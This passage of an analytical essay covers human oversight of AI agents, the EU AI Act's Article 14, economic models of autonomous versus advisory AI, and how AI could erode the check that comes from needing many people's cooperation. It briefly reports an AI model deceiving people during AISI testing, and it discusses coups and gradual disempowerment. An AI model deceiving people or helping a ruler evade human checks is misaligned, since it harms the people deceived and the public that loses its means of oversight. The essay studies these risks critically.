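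This works best when a rule already specifies which controls a careful company would have. AISI had less guidance. It wrote that the behaviour was more severe than it had anticipated, and that it had been unclear whether models with safety training needed instructions not to deceive people. More than one organisation may also have been at fault, since Anthropic had trained the model and AISI had opened the internet connection and switched off the filters. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that this and similar incidents have raised questions about liability.

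Ordinary businesses can divide responsibility in the same way, so that each can point to something somebody else should have done. In Shi and DiFranzo's account, a developer may document its safeguards while the company using the model gives it far too much access. Another company may keep detailed records but offer no way to complain about a particular action.

Each published account of an agent's action makes it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen a similar one. After AISI's report, an organisation that gives an agent open internet access and a very difficult task can hardly claim that deception was unforeseeable. This is an argument for making such reports compulsory, as Thallam suggests Congress could do.

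A company might also try to fill the gap by naming an employee as the agent's supervisor. Blaming this person is fair only if they could have recognised the harmful act and stopped it. Someone approving Knight's orders one by one could have done neither at 1,500 orders a second. Nearly all the testers who saw Anthropic's dangerous command late in a session let it through. If almost anybody in the job would have made the same mistake, blaming the supervisor lets whoever designed the job escape blame. Dismissing the supervisor protects nobody, because the next one will probably make the same mistake.

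Some supervisors have real control, however. AISI's security staff had their own source of information, the authority to shut down the tests and enough time for a shutdown to make a difference. They could fairly have been blamed for ignoring the alert. It is harder to say whether the bank employees in the SCHUFA case had real control, since they were free to disregard a credit score but may have had little reason to doubt it.

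### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

European law tries to ensure that supervisors have this kind of control. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which would rule out a supervisor in name only.

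The high-risk category includes AI used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An airline's booking agent would probably fall outside it. These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

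Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an action before it happens. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Other high-risk systems can act directly and still comply, as long as someone can step in.

A stop button lets supervisors halt a system, but it doesn't help them recognise a harmful action. Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses this by requiring that supervisors be able to understand the system and stay aware of automation bias. These requirements are much harder to verify than a stop button. An inspector can test the button by pressing it, but would have to plant a harmful action to test whether supervisors recognise one.

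## What AI output is worth, and to whom, without people in between

The argument that people stay between an AI and the world is used to conclude that an AI's answer is worth only what people make of it, as well as to draw a conclusion about oversight. The claim about worth can mean three different things.

- **The production claim:** only people can turn an answer into a benefit.
- **The benefit claim:** the benefit goes to people.
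- **The understanding claim:** a result has its full worth only if people understand it.

Suppose an insulin pump measures its wearer's blood sugar and adjusts the dose while she sleeps. Nobody gives or approves the dose, so the production claim is false. But the wearer is still the one who benefits. She would gain nothing more by understanding the pump's calculations, though she might gain a lot by understanding a mathematical proof. Direct action disproves the production claim but leaves the other two open.

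Whether an AI's output is beneficial depends on whose welfare counts. If an AI restores a marsh that nobody visits, the work is worth something only if the birds' welfare matters. The same is true if the AI only tells people where to dig. In practice, most disagreement is about which people benefit. Economists have studied this by comparing AI that does work with AI that only gives advice.

### Workers, solvers and two kinds of AI

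*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models an economy in which people handle problems such as drafting contracts or answering customers. Problems vary randomly in difficulty, and each solved problem produces one unit of output. Each person has one unit of working time and a knowledge level, *z*, which is the share of problems they can solve alone.

People earn more by forming firms. The less knowledgeable become workers, who take on problems and ask for help when they get stuck. The more knowledgeable become solvers, who only answer questions. Each question takes up a share *h* of the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer. A solver can therefore help 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)) workers with knowledge *z*. If *h* is 0.5 and the workers can solve 60 per cent of problems alone, one solver can help five of them.

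Ide and Talamàs model AI as a technology that converts computing power into any number of agents, all with the same knowledge. They compare an autonomous AI, which can do whatever a person with its knowledge can do, including taking on problems as a worker, with a co-pilot, which can only answer workers' questions. The co-pilot is a tool AI in the sense used here.

They also assume that there are more AI agents than people can work with. Leftover autonomous agents work alone, so renting any autonomous agent costs as much as it could produce alone. Leftover co-pilots sit idle, and competition between their owners pushes the rent down to zero.

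### One economy under three arrangements

Ide and Talamàs prove that total output is higher with autonomous AI. They also find that autonomy mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while co-pilots mainly benefit the least knowledgeable.

To apply their formulas to a small example, suppose knowledge is spread evenly across the population, a question takes half a unit of time, the AI can solve 85 per cent of problems, and there are three AI agents for each person. All amounts are in units of output.

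| | No AI | Autonomous AI | Co-pilot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Wage of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Average wage | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Income from computing power, per person | 0 | 2.55 | 0 |
| Total output per person | 0.69 | 3.26 | 0.87 |

The least knowledgeable person can't solve any problems alone, so she takes them all to the AI, which solves 85 per cent of them. With a free co-pilot, she keeps all of the resulting output, 0.85. An autonomous AI gives equally good advice, but each question takes up half a unit of an agent's time, in which the agent could have produced 0.425 by itself. Her firm must pay that much for the advice, leaving her with 0.425.

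The most knowledgeable person can solve every problem. If AI agents can be workers, each one needs her help with only 15 per cent of its problems, so she can help about 13.3 of them. She raises the output of each from 0.85 to 1, which adds 2 units in total, and she earns all of it. If AI can only advise, she has no AI workers to help, and people can get advice from the free co-pilot instead of from her, so she earns less than she did before AI existed.

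A weaker autonomous AI can leave the least knowledgeable people worse off. If it solves only 42.5 per cent of problems, their wage falls from 0.36 to 0.27 because the best human solvers switch to helping AI workers. The same AI would raise their wage to about 0.43 if it worked as a co-pilot.

Some evidence supports both patterns. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of a customer support centre in which an AI assistant made less skilled staff much more productive but barely helped experienced staff. They also cite a study of job advertisements, in which openings for entry-level office jobs fell after ChatGPT's release while openings for executives rose. They take this as a sign that companies saw AI as a basic co-worker. The advertisements are weaker evidence, since hiring could have changed for other reasons.

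### What a limit on autonomy would cost

Compared with autonomous AI, a rule that allowed only co-pilots would double the wage of the least knowledgeable person in the example, but it would cut total output by nearly three quarters. The size of this cut depends on the number of AI agents, which is an invented figure. With more agents, the autonomous economy would produce more, but wages would stay the same and all the extra income would go to the owners of computing power.

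Ide and Talamàs describe this as a trade-off between output and inequality. A government could ease it by allowing autonomous AI and sharing the proceeds. In the example, dividing one sixth of the income from computing power equally among everyone would add 0.425 to each person's income. The least knowledgeable would then have 0.85, the same as under the rule, and everyone else would have more than under the rule. This would work only if the government could collect the money, which depends partly on political power.

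The model probably makes both policies look easier than they are, because it treats the amount of computing power as fixed. If co-pilots earned their owners nothing, companies would stop building data centres, and the free advice would eventually become scarce. A tax on computing power could also discourage building, but by less. Ide and Talamàs show that their results still hold when computing power has a small positive price.

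The model also leaves out the reasons given so far for limiting autonomy. Its AI agents sometimes fail to solve a problem, but they never delete a database or deceive a stranger. If autonomous agents did such things often enough, the harm would have to be subtracted from the 3.26. The model estimates how much is lost by keeping people in the path, and people who value oversight may think it worth that loss.

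### When the last human step pays well

The most knowledgeable person in the model keeps her wage of 2 even if the AI gets much better, as long as it sometimes needs help. If AI workers needed help with only one problem in 1,000, she could help 2,000 of them. Her help would add very little to each one's output, but still 2 units in total. Once the AI never needed help, she could only work alone, as an AI agent does, and would earn 1. Ide and Talamàs confirm that the most knowledgeable people lose from an AI that can solve everything.

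A scarce human step can therefore become more valuable as AI takes over the work around it, and then lose that extra value when AI can do that step too. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds the same pattern for whole economies. When machines can do only some steps of a complex task, demand for human work in the remaining steps rises, and the shortage of that work holds back growth. Demand for human work falls once machines can do every step.

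Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, explain how this works within a single job. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among a job's tasks, and the qualities of those tasks are multiplied together, so one bad task spoils the whole product.

Suppose a job has three tasks and a worker has six hours. If the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, the worker spends two hours on each and produces 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

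| Tasks done by AI, each at quality 2 | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 |
| One | 3 | 18 |
| Two | 6 | 24 |
| All three | No worker | 8 |

The AI in this example is no better at any task than the worker was at the start. Output rises because the worker can concentrate on fewer tasks. When the worker has only one task left, they add 16 units that the AI could not supply. If the AI's quality on that task rose from 2 to 6, the firm could produce 24 units without the worker and would pay a person no more than the AI costs.

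The AI can be useful even if it is worse than the worker. When it takes over one task, output rises as long as the AI's quality is above 8/9, which is less than half the worker's original quality. The general condition, which Imas gives in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, is that the gain from concentrating on fewer tasks must outweigh any loss of quality on the automated ones.

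Being more productive doesn't guarantee a worker's job or pay. Imas imagines ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten, but customers still want only ten a day, nine will lose their jobs. If lower prices lead customers to buy hundreds a day, the firm will hire more people. Jobs with few tasks are also at greater risk. A long-haul truck driver has little left to do once the truck drives itself, while a management consultant who no longer makes slides still has clients to see.

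Pay also depends on how many people can do the remaining step. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes research on this by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping and leaves the difficult exceptions, fewer people are qualified for the job and wages can rise. Wages can fall if software takes over the expert part of a job, because more people can do what is left.

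A law that requires a person to approve what an AI does makes approval essential, but approvers will be well paid only if few people qualify. Almost anybody could replace an approver who only clicks "yes". A law that required approvers to have expertise would create better-paid jobs and would probably provide better oversight.

### When AI can do all the work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens to wages in the long run if AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy and delivering goods, while supplementary work may include hospitality, crafts and academic economics.

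Restrepo proves that AI will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. If people alone did one kind, it would stay scarce while everything else grew, so moving some computing power to it would raise output. People may do some supplementary work without AI, because computing power is more useful elsewhere.

Wages in this economy don't fall to zero. If a person does work that would otherwise use $20 of computing power, an employer will pay up to $20 for it, because that computing power can then do something else. This cap applies to supplementary work too. The scarcity premium, the extra pay a person earned because no machine could do the job, disappears when AI takes over the last task that needed that person's skill.

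A person would earn nothing for doing a step only if AI could do it too and the computing power had no other use. Ide and Talamàs examine a similar case in an extension of their model, where there is so much computing power that AI agents run out of problems to work on. In that case, everybody who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

In Restrepo's model, output grows with computing power while wages stay at their cap. Suppose wages are fixed at 50 while output grows from 100 to 10,000. Workers are no poorer, but their share of income falls from 50 to 0.5 per cent, and nearly all the rest goes to the owners of computing power. Restrepo suggests sharing this income through a universal payment or by treating computing power as a public resource, like land.

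Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI, though individual workers can earn less. A representative group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy their combined wages can't fall below that. The argument fails if people need something else that is scarce, such as land or energy, because the AI economy could outbid the zone for it, though he expects AI to increase the supply of such things.

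The long run may take a very long time to arrive. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, while all the world's computers together can manage about 10<sup>21</sup>. Computing power would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match 8 billion brains. But an AI may need far fewer operations than a brain to do a particular job, in which case wages would be capped at a lower level and labour's share would shrink sooner.

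Restrepo's results also depend on the assumption that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when a tireless AI that knew them perfectly was available. His argument is reasonable for therapy, where the patient wants to get better, but less convincing for goods that people value because a person provides them, such as a football match or a concert.

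Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* describes a case where such goods keep human income high. Each additional machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the last, and the total satisfaction these goods can give has an upper limit. In the example, the satisfaction from *K* units is 10(1 − *e*<sup>−*K*</sup>), and prices are proportional to the satisfaction one more unit would add. When *K* rises from 2 to 8, spending on machine-made goods falls by about 99 per cent relative to spending on human work. Machine-made goods become so cheap that most spending goes to people.

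For these goods, the production claim remains true, because an AI can't supply a performance by a human. Whether these goods could support most of the population is uncertain. The result requires people to have nearly all they want of everything machines can make, but machines might keep making new things that people want.

### Whether people have to understand a result

The value of some results may lie in understanding them. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, applied this view to AI in a declaration. An OpenAI system had just solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a prize of $1 million each. In the declaration, reproduced in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), the medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

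The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that a solution used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians would discuss and simplify those ideas for years, ideally until they fitted into a student textbook. AI companies can now produce solutions much faster than people can absorb them, and often announce them before anyone has written them up properly. Such a solution doesn't show that people have understood anything new.

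This combines a claim about what mathematics is for with a prediction that if people stop struggling with problems, fewer will learn to ask good new questions. Even someone who cares only about results would have to take the prediction seriously, at least until AI systems can choose worthwhile questions too.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, puts more value on the results. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians already use theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen also says that finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific problem, and that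 nobody regrets that satellite navigation now does it for people with no expertise.

The comparison with navigation works for results that people use. Mathematicians had proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and Claude's proof of the hypothesis made those theorems certain even for people who couldn't follow the proof. The comparison works less well for a theorem with no application, because a mathematician may care about it mainly for what its proof explains, while a sailor wants to know where the ship is.

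In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) thinks the solution deserved a celebration. He observes that the prize rewarded whoever found a solution, not the people who learned something by trying. When Grigori Perelman solved another of the seven problems in 2002, mathematicians offered him a Fields Medal and didn't mourn the loss of the problem. Gans adds that anyone who benefits from working on a problem can still do so after it is solved, though he admits they may lack the motivation.

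Perelman's case is different because mathematicians had years to study his proof before the next problem of that kind was solved, whereas the medallists are worried about a rapid succession of solutions. But Gans is right that mathematicians helped make solutions the measure of success. M. Levent Doğan, the other contributor to Proofs and Prompts, similarly argues that universities have long judged researchers by their lists of publications, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing what universities reward.

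Some mathematicians who value understanding also reject the declaration's order of priorities. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum between mathematicians who value understanding as a way to solve problems and those who value problems as a way to gain understanding. He doesn't think either attitude is wrong.

Gowers also gives an example of how a failed attempt can teach someone things that a ready-made proof would not. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He found that something similar happens with every power. This didn't prove the theorem, but when he later studied such sequences at school, he understood them much better than he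 would have otherwise.

AI may also make work less satisfying without taking away the job. In Gans's *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), a developer can profit by publicly demonstrating a machine before selling it, because the demonstration makes the same work less meaningful for people and so increases demand for the machine. An AI that solves a famous mathematical problem gives a very public demonstration. If this discourages mathematicians, that is a real loss to them, but whether the solution is worth less when nobody understands it is a separate question.

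The understanding claim is therefore true of only some results. The insulin pump's wearer gets the full benefit without understanding anything, while a student who wants to know why a theorem is true gets almost nothing from a certificate that the proof is correct. An AI can explain the proof, as several models have helped Rubinstein do for the Riemann hypothesis, but the student still has to follow the explanation themselves, and faster computers don't make them read faster.

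## Whether needing many people limits power

AI that takes over people's work may reduce their power as well as their wages. An employer who depends on staff has to consider what they want, and a government that depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. So far, the person between an AI and the world has mostly been a single reader of a single answer. In a ministry or an army, thousands of people carry out a decision, and needing their cooperation may restrain whoever is in charge.

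### How institutions depend on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have broadly served people because they needed people to function. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also simply by being needed. A state that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, whether or not anyone votes for them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed may matter even more than voting, but is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state that could do without people.

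In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to workers' pay. Companies therefore sell mostly to people who earned their money by working. If AI does the work, workers no longer receive that money unless a government redistributes it, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

A state needs people to pay taxes, serve in its army and police, and write and apply its laws. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its secret police. A government cannot harm its soldiers' families too badly, because the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and officials can also refuse an order or apply a law less harshly than its wording allows.

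People can also limit a government's power by withholding taxes. Suppose citizens supply 80 per cent of a government's revenue, and a protest stops a quarter of their payments. The government loses 20 per cent of its revenue and will probably have to negotiate. If citizens supply only 10 per cent because AI companies pay the rest, the government loses 2.5 per cent of its revenue in the same protest.

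Kulveit and colleagues give the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue, as an existing example. Its government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, authoritarian governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations. But a few examples can't establish a general rule, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

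If AI systems replace people, both kinds of influence weaken. Strikers have little leverage over a company that can do without them. Losses in one area also spread to others, since a company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of those profits lobbying against rules that would protect workers. This can happen even if no AI seeks power, because companies and governments adopt AI for fear of falling behind their rivals, and each step may look sensible. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable but no longer decide much. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

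Sharing the income from computing power would ease the loss of wages but could make the political problem worse. A government depends on the citizens it taxes, but that dependence is reversed when they live on government payments.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is open to doubt because voters who saw their influence shrinking might interrupt the progress while they still could.

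### Slow drift and seizure by a few

A small group might also remove the check on purpose. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many others to help, or at least not to resist. Soldiers have to control the streets, officials have to keep issuing orders, and engineers have to keep the electricity on. If AI systems could do this work and obeyed the plotters instead of the law, a coup would need very few people.

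Slow drift requires only that competition continue for years, and nobody has to intend it. A seizure of power might take only days, but it requires somebody who intends it and controls capable systems at the right moment. A coup leaves identifiable people in power, whereas after a long drift perhaps nobody holds it.

According to the tool argument, some person chose what happened. This is true of a coup but not of slow drift, where people can approve every step without anyone choosing the outcome, just as drivers who all take the same back street can cause a traffic jam that none of them chose.

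A precaution against one danger may do little about the other. Engineers could hinder a coup by building military AI that refuses to help overthrow a government, but ministries could still gradually replace their staff with AI. Taxing AI companies to pay for human jobs might slow this replacement, but it would not stop a general with enough armed robots from seizing power.

### A ruler with a near-perfect tool

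Suppose a president loses an election and wants to stay in office. He has a near-perfect tool that answers only to him.

A ruler with tool AI no longer needs lawyers to find a pretext, analysts to work out who will resist, or advisers to plan the timing. Any of them might have objected, resigned or told a newspaper. But the tool's answers have no effect until police officers and soldiers act on them, so a large part of the old check on his power remains.

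The tool could help him get around these people too, by dividing the plan into tasks that look harmless separately. One clerk might update a list of addresses, another book buses and a third close a road for repairs. Like the courier with the sealed box, each could refuse but would see no reason to, so needing many people limits power only if enough of them can tell what they are helping to do.

Now suppose the president also gets machines that can guard buildings and make arrests, but only with his approval. He reads every plan carefully, rejects the ones he dislikes and presses the button himself. By the tests for the four roles, he chooses the task, judges the plan and approves it. Human mediation still holds, but the president has all the control that the tool argument promises and nobody else has any.

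An AI's output is subject to mediation by one if it needs only one person's approval to take effect, and to mediation by many if it needs the cooperation of a large number of people who understand what they are doing and could stop it by refusing together. A rule that a human must approve everything an AI does guarantees only mediation by one. A single user could follow that rule and still use AI to do without thousands of people whose cooperation would otherwise be needed.

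The check weakens long before machines do all the work. Suppose it takes 6,000 guards to hold the capital, and the president employs 10,000.

| Guards' work done by machines | Guards still needed | Refusals needed to stop the president |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | More than 4,000 |
| 3,000 guards' worth | 3,000 | More than 7,000 |
| 5,000 guards' worth | 1,000 | More than 9,000 |
| 6,000 guards' worth | None | No number is enough |

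Once the machines do the work of 5,000 guards, the president needs only the most loyal tenth of his force. If he dismisses the rest and spends the same amount on wages, he can pay each remaining guard ten times as much.

The machines will need technicians, who could switch them off. These few people may gain leverage, much as a worker becomes more valuable by doing the last task that AI cannot. But a dozen technicians are easier to watch, bribe or threaten than 10,000 guards.

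Karnofsky thought a very capable tool would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks by others. But a president who needs nobody's help can choose whether to accept those checks.

### Whether the ruler would keep the power

The president would be very short of time if he ruled without other people. If he is awake for 16 hours a day and spends a minute on each decision, he can make 960 decisions a day. If his state has to make a million a day, he can consider fewer than one in 1,000. He could approve the rest in bulk without knowing what they were, bring back some officials, or let AI systems act directly.

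Anthony Aguirre, whose proposals for tool AI would limit autonomy, argues that even a ruler would lose his power by making superintelligent systems autonomous. In his essay *Control Inversion*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, he writes that a tool gives people power, but AI will increasingly absorb it as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. He expects whoever wins the race to superintelligence to end up in conflict with something faster and more capable than any human, and to lose, whatever limits they set at the start. He therefore calls the race self-defeating.

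Some of this follows from the shortage of time. If a ruler leaves nearly every decision to AI agents, they do most of the ruling, even if they obey him perfectly. They would conflict with him only if they pursued something he doesn't want. A near-perfect tool has no goals of its own, so it would give power to its user, as Aguirre says tools do. His argument gives an ambitious ruler a reason to avoid superintelligent agents, but people would still be at risk from a ruler who is content with tools and simpler machines.

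### Past tyrannies, new checks and the pace of change

Governments have been tyrannical even while they depended on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such governments have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but argue that people still had some influence over these systems, which eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs.

Needing many people limits a ruler's power only weakly. A ruler can rely on one group to persecute another, and a slave owner needs people's labour but not their consent. Dependence protects only those who can withhold something the ruler needs. The limit is still worth keeping, because a government that didn't need people could stay in power even after failing all of them.

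A more hopeful objection is that people can design new checks as the old ones disappear. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several, including:

- mandatory human oversight of critical decisions
- restrictions on AI systems owning assets
- taxes on AI revenue that pay for human participation in important sectors
- faster and more representative democratic procedures
- AI delegates that argue for people's interests.

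"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) also proposes tracking how much influence people have lost, for instance by measuring what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make. It argues that limits on AI will probably serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a limit the more it costs them, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't. It also states that, at the time of writing, nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

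A law could try to restore mediation by many directly, for example by requiring nine of twelve officials from separate institutions to approve any order to an automated police force. The president would then have to win over nine people instead of thousands. The officials would also have to judge his orders much better than Anthropic's testers judged dangerous commands, and they would need some way to stop the machines if he ignored their decision. The old check needed no such enforcement, because an army could not act if its soldiers refused.

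Lawmakers may have time to respond. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, rejects what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. In an October 2026 lecture, he argued that its believers have overestimated how fast AI will displace people, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is now if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago. He admitted that he could be wrong, and said that many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors.

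Ball's evidence counts against the most rapid forms of drift. But unemployment is a poor measure of how much a ruler needs people, since an army could replace its soldiers while most civilians kept their jobs. Lawmakers can be slow too, as the EU's delay to its oversight rules for high-risk AI shows. In *The Silent Consensus*, the published version of his lecture, Ball (2026) also expects officials to make much of AI policy while dealing with overlapping emergencies.

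### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 25, reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills's sources said that some employees expect people to hand over authority safely and believe that in many cases they should. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, in which refusing to hand over control starts to look irrational or even unethical once AI demonstrably prevents more deaths than people do.

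Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

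Rival executives had been arguing for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Elon Musk, who was less hopeful, has long predicted that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", though he supports technology that would connect human brains to computers so that people keep some advantage.

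In a reply the same day, Amodei wrote that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei also called letting AI govern "a terrible idea". He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if giving up self-determination would be more efficient.

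He distinguished governing from completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating such tasks is often clearly desirable and will save many lives, Mills reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). He would accept slowing or stopping some uses to limit job losses, and restricting how autonomously AI can develop more powerful AI. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him about the slogans.

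Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report and had covered Anthropic's response at length. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly reject government by AI, and their companies build systems that automate work. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve Kulveit and colleagues' worry, because governing consists largely of tasks. A state could automate tax collection, border control and policing one at a time, with an elected minister approving each change, until it needed very few of its citizens. Autonomous weapons are the clearest case, because replacing all soldiers with them would leave nobody in the army who could refuse an order.

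Calls for human control also don't specify how many people should have it. The president in the thought experiment could promise that AI would be "just a tool" and keep his word. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* is more specific. It states that human institutions should keep the leading role in world affairs, and it also proposes that law should, where possible, empower individuals and small organisations rather than centralise power.
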